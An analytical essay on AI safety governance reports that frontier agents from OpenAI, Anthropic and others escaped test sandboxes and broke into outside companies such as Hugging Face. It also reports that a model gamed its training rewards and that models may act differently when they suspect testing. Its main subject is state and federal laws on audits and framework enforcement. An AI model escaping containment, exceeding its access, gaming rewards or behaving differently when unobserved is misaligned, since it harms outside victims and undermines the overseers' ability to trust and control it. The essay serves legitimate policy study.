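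METR, UK AISI and a third evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Mythos 5.2 before release, and METR did not object to releasing it. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold it had set for itself, and Anthropic had the final say.

There is also some evidence from Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had fixed part of the summer's problem. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect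 one.

Google and Meta confirmed their models' break-ins only after press reports, and they disclosed less than OpenAI and Anthropic about how they responded. Mark Zuckerberg later said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If those concerns were the real reason, the delay would count as a costly response. No comparable finding has been established for xAI, but that may be because outsiders have examined its models so little.

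### Visible harm or public exposure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted valuable work within weeks of learning that their models had broken into other companies, although no law required it. These cases may suggest that companies stop when they can see the harm. A less generous reading is that they stop only after the public finds out, and that they set the terms themselves.

The effects of harm and publicity are hard to separate because the two often came together. The most useful evidence comes from problems that a company knew about before outsiders did. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents break out of their restrictions, and the work continued. OpenAI paused training after Hugging Face went public about the attack. Anthropic checked its old records only after OpenAI's disclosure, when some of the break-ins were already months old. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public depends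 on companies to report such incidents. That is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but it holds for Anthropic's, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

Other evidence counts against the less generous reading. In February 2026, months before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

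These examples have limits. Anthropic described its spring measures only on 31 August, when it had a reputation to repair, and no outsider has confirmed them. A model that cheats is also a worse product, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to act in February and April. OpenAI shelved its model after two months of bad publicity, when another accident would have harmed it far more than in June. In the two-firm example, F is the loss a company expects if outsiders learn of a failure, and the attack on Hugging Face had probably raised it.

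Companies do sometimes stop before public exposure, though exposure seems to make them much more willing to. There is stronger evidence that companies control the terms. In every case, the company decided what to stop, for how long, and whether its repairs were good enough to start again. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only within the dates and questions that OpenAI had agreed to. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the same attack in late August. Unlike METR, the office doesn't need OpenAI's agreement to request documents.

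## Laws that require outside audits or enforce company promises

Governments can limit companies' discretion over safety by punishing those that break their own published rules or mislead the public, or by requiring outside audits. In the two-firm example, fines and court orders raise F, the amount a firm loses if outsiders learn of a breach. Compulsory audits mainly raise p, the chance that outsiders learn of it.

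### Holding companies to their own words

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026 and puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A company that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but safety staff can sue a company that punishes them for reporting dangers.

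A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company in this group. The act probably matters more because it lets the attorney general sue a company, and a broken promise would get much more attention in court than on a blog.

The Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices can apply to blog posts and advertisements as well as safety frameworks. The agency's 2026 inquiry into AI companies concerns such practices and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

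The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks after confirming the inquiry, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an Axios source, adds that the agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials matter because a deception case must be based on something the company told the public.

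Such a case is strongest against a plain statement of fact. If a company says it isolates its tests from the internet and its records show that it doesn't, the FTC can compare the statement with the records. It would have much more trouble building a case on Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in some situations.

### Why a company may promise less

Suppose one developer promises to repeat its danger tests every three months and another promises to repeat them "regularly". If both repeat them after three months and three days, only the first has broken its framework. (Anthropic missed a three-month limit by three days in 2024, before any such law existed.) A lawyer who reads the framework before publication will therefore prefer "regularly".

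A company can also weaken a promise it has already made. The Illinois General Assembly has since passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its engrossed text, which preceded the signed act, lets a developer make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can challenge the justification, but nobody has to approve the change.

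A company can also keep its voluntary promises in a separate document from the one the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's act and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets the company keep making ambitious promises in a document that the act's penalties may not cover, although the rules on deceptive claims still apply.

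Little evidence so far suggests that fear of penalties has weakened companies' promises. Less than two months after the California act took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave other reasons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about rivals in early 2025, before the act became law. Competition seems to explain these retreats better than fear of penalties does.

A law can limit this side effect by setting a minimum. The Illinois text lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the developer still chooses where to set the thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would go further. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an outside verifier would judge whether the largest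 developers' frameworks are adequate. A developer might then fail for promising too little, even if it kept every promise.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

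In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community. He also claims that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. Press reports mention no claim under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The second claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta's office says the company assured people that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a company can't avoid it by promising less.

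Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. A court order would probably matter more than the money, because a judge would then help decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough.

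OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. Other developers' models did break into real companies too, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's assurances were true. The independent report can't show this either, because METR's inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or the warning signs in May.

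The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint says the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the complaint is accurate, California received far less in several weeks of legal demands than METR, which OpenAI had invited, received in six days, including about 1,300 transcripts. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to give the state only what it must. But unlike METR, the state can ask a court to compel an answer if the company refuses.

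In the latest reports, from late November, Bonta was explaining the new suit in his newsletter (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court had yet tested his allegations.

### Which laws require an outside check?

In mid-2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York do not require them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the Illinois act may begin a new phase of regulation in which states verify companies' claims as well as require disclosure.

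California instead regulates the auditors. On 9 September 2026 it enacted AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, under which a state agency will designate expert "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or a verification organization.

The FRONTIER Act would require an auditor to examine whether a developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, it would also require a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough.

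The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't make them hire an outside auditor. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so.

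| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must admit an outsider | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years; a verifier as well above $5 billion and $10 billion | Signatories of the code, with exceptions; any developer the Commission decides to evaluate |
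| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer for the audit; not established for the verifier | The developer under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; pay can't depend on the result | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | No financial interest for auditors; independence from the AI industry for verifiers | The Commission's experts must be independent of all AI providers |
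| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Details of the auditors, not the audits | Frameworks and reports on models; not established for audits | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to address the risk |
| After a failure | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The auditor can lose its registration | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
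| Date | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for verifiers by January 2028; register by January 2029 | Audits within a year of enactment | Duties since August 2025; fines due from August 2026 |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it followed its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with lax thresholds could pass every year. The audit should still expose a developer that skips its own tests or ignores its own rules.

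The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. The developer redacts the report before publishing it and must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. In the engrossed text, even the attorney general gets the report with redactions. These rules protect trade secrets, so most of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment could probably stay secret under them.

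The engrossed text also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list the outside auditor among the protected recipients. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, would have to look for protection elsewhere.

The Illinois text requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a report for any loss of control of a frontier model. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under the Illinois text OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk.

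Penalties differ even more. If a company broke its framework for 60 days by releasing a faulty model instead of delaying it, Illinois could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty could reach $60 million, at the daily rate in a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That would give American AI evaluators the kind of backing that INPO gets from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though only in an emergency.

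### A consultancy that sells the developer's models

Suppose a consultancy earns $100 million a year in commission by selling a developer's models to its clients. It owns no shares in the developer, which offers it $3 million for an audit. These figures are invented, but Accenture is in a comparable position with Anthropic.

In Illinois, the consultancy qualifies if "financial interest" means only shares or loans, but not if it includes income that rises with the developer's sales. The engrossed text doesn't define the term. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest of the staff who worked on the audit, but the text doesn't clearly require it to disclose the firm's commission.

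AB 1405 is clearer because it bars auditors with a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A commission more than thirty times the audit fee would surely do so. The bill also bars auditors from assessing systems they helped to build. But licensed accountants who meet their profession's standards automatically count as complying. An accounting firm that sold the same models would therefore answer to the profession's independence rules and the state's accountancy board.

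The same consultancy might do better under SB 813, which requires the state agency to consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. The consultancy could offer to keep its auditors separate from its sales staff, and the agency would have to decide whether that was enough. The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

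The FRONTIER Act uses the same wording as Illinois for compliance audits, so it has the same ambiguity. But a licensed verifier would have to show independence from the whole AI industry. The consultancy would almost certainly fail this test, even for assessing a rival of the company whose models it sells. It would also fail to qualify as one of the European Commission's experts. It would have a better chance under the European code, which lets the developer choose the evaluator.

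The industry-wide test is the safest of these definitions, but it could exclude some very capable evaluators. Irregular relies on developers for its income, so it would probably not qualify. METR takes no fees from them, but the official who issues licences would have to decide whether its free use of their models compromises its independence.

None of the three American measures clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial substitute. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier that approved an unsafe model to please a client would therefore risk its whole business for one client's fees. The threat would be weaker if officials seldom reviewed past approvals, because catastrophes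 are rare and an undeserved approval could go unnoticed for years.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois act, which requires audits only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a company with a tenth of that revenue, but only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. These laws also cost governments money. California officials estimated that an earlier version of the auditors' register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), though auditors' registration fees should cover some of this.

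A more serious worry is that an audit of whether a company followed its procedures can turn into box-ticking, where the auditor only looks for signatures and dates. The FRONTIER Act would instead require verifiers to judge the risk itself. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers to do this rather than writing technical standards into the law, which would soon go out of date. But the bill defines acceptable risk as a level that a model's expected benefits outweigh. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer that can choose between them will prefer the more optimistic one.

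There may also be too few auditors. The trade association CCIA has argued that no credible independent system of AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Supporters can reasonably reply that the Illinois audits don't start until 2028 and that guaranteed demand will attract auditors. But California's register may not open until a year after the first Illinois audits are due, so some developers may hire their first auditors before any state has a list of them.

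Companies can't easily escape these laws by moving. The engrossed Illinois act has no exemption for developers based in other states, and its separate registration duty applies to any large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Illinois customers. There is also some evidence from California that such laws don't drive companies away, since the state attracted about 90 per cent of American venture capital in 2026, the first year of its Transparency Act. But half of its AI funding was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and publishing a framework is a much lighter duty than letting in an auditor.

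These laws are harder to enforce against foreign rivals. A Chinese developer that sells its models in Illinois may have to obey the same law, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If the developer publishes its model weights, Americans can run the model without its help. The objection that foreign rivals will catch up is strongest against laws that delay releases. A yearly audit that doesn't delay them reduces a developer's lead very little.

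Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, is more concerned about a patchwork of state rules. His office describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would keep the United States ahead in AI. The bill would override new state requirements for transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic AI risks, though states could still enforce consumer protection law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate demanding mandatory independent audits and government-set standards, but opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

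Developers would have up to a year after the FRONTIER Act's passage to arrange their first compliance audit. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and it overrode state laws at once, it would cancel the Illinois audits due in January 2028 and might not replace them until that summer. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill addresses the patchwork problem by letting a developer comply by following a federal law that state officials have found to be at least as strict, including on independent audits.

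### Who supports these laws, and what they may gain

OpenAI backed the Illinois act while trade groups opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessments, though not the whole bill. CBS describes this as the first federal requirement for outside assessment that the company has backed.

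OpenAI has already arranged for outside assessments, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a rival that has made no such arrangements. The law would also prevent rivals from saving time and money by refusing to admit assessors. In the two-firm example, a firm that wants to keep its promise does better if the law makes the other firm keep it too. This is a respectable reason to support a law, even if the law is also good for the firm's business. A single federal standard might also spare OpenAI from stricter state rules.

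Anthropic endorsed California's Transparency Act in September 2025. Its safety framework had been public since 2023, so the act required little from Anthropic but a good deal from slower rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code of practice, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Some of the evaluators' supporters have interests too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, as the bill's source. Early versions gave developers a strong incentive to use verifiers, because certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over harm from the model. Legislators first reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption. A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not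 conclusive evidence. Companies therefore can't buy protection from lawsuits with an easy audit, but they also have less reason to pay for a rigorous one.

Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, particularly its market of competing verifiers. It asked Congress to give the government ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism is fair because, under the bill as introduced, a verifier could find a serious weakness months before a release, but the emergency power to stop the model would apply only if the danger was imminent.
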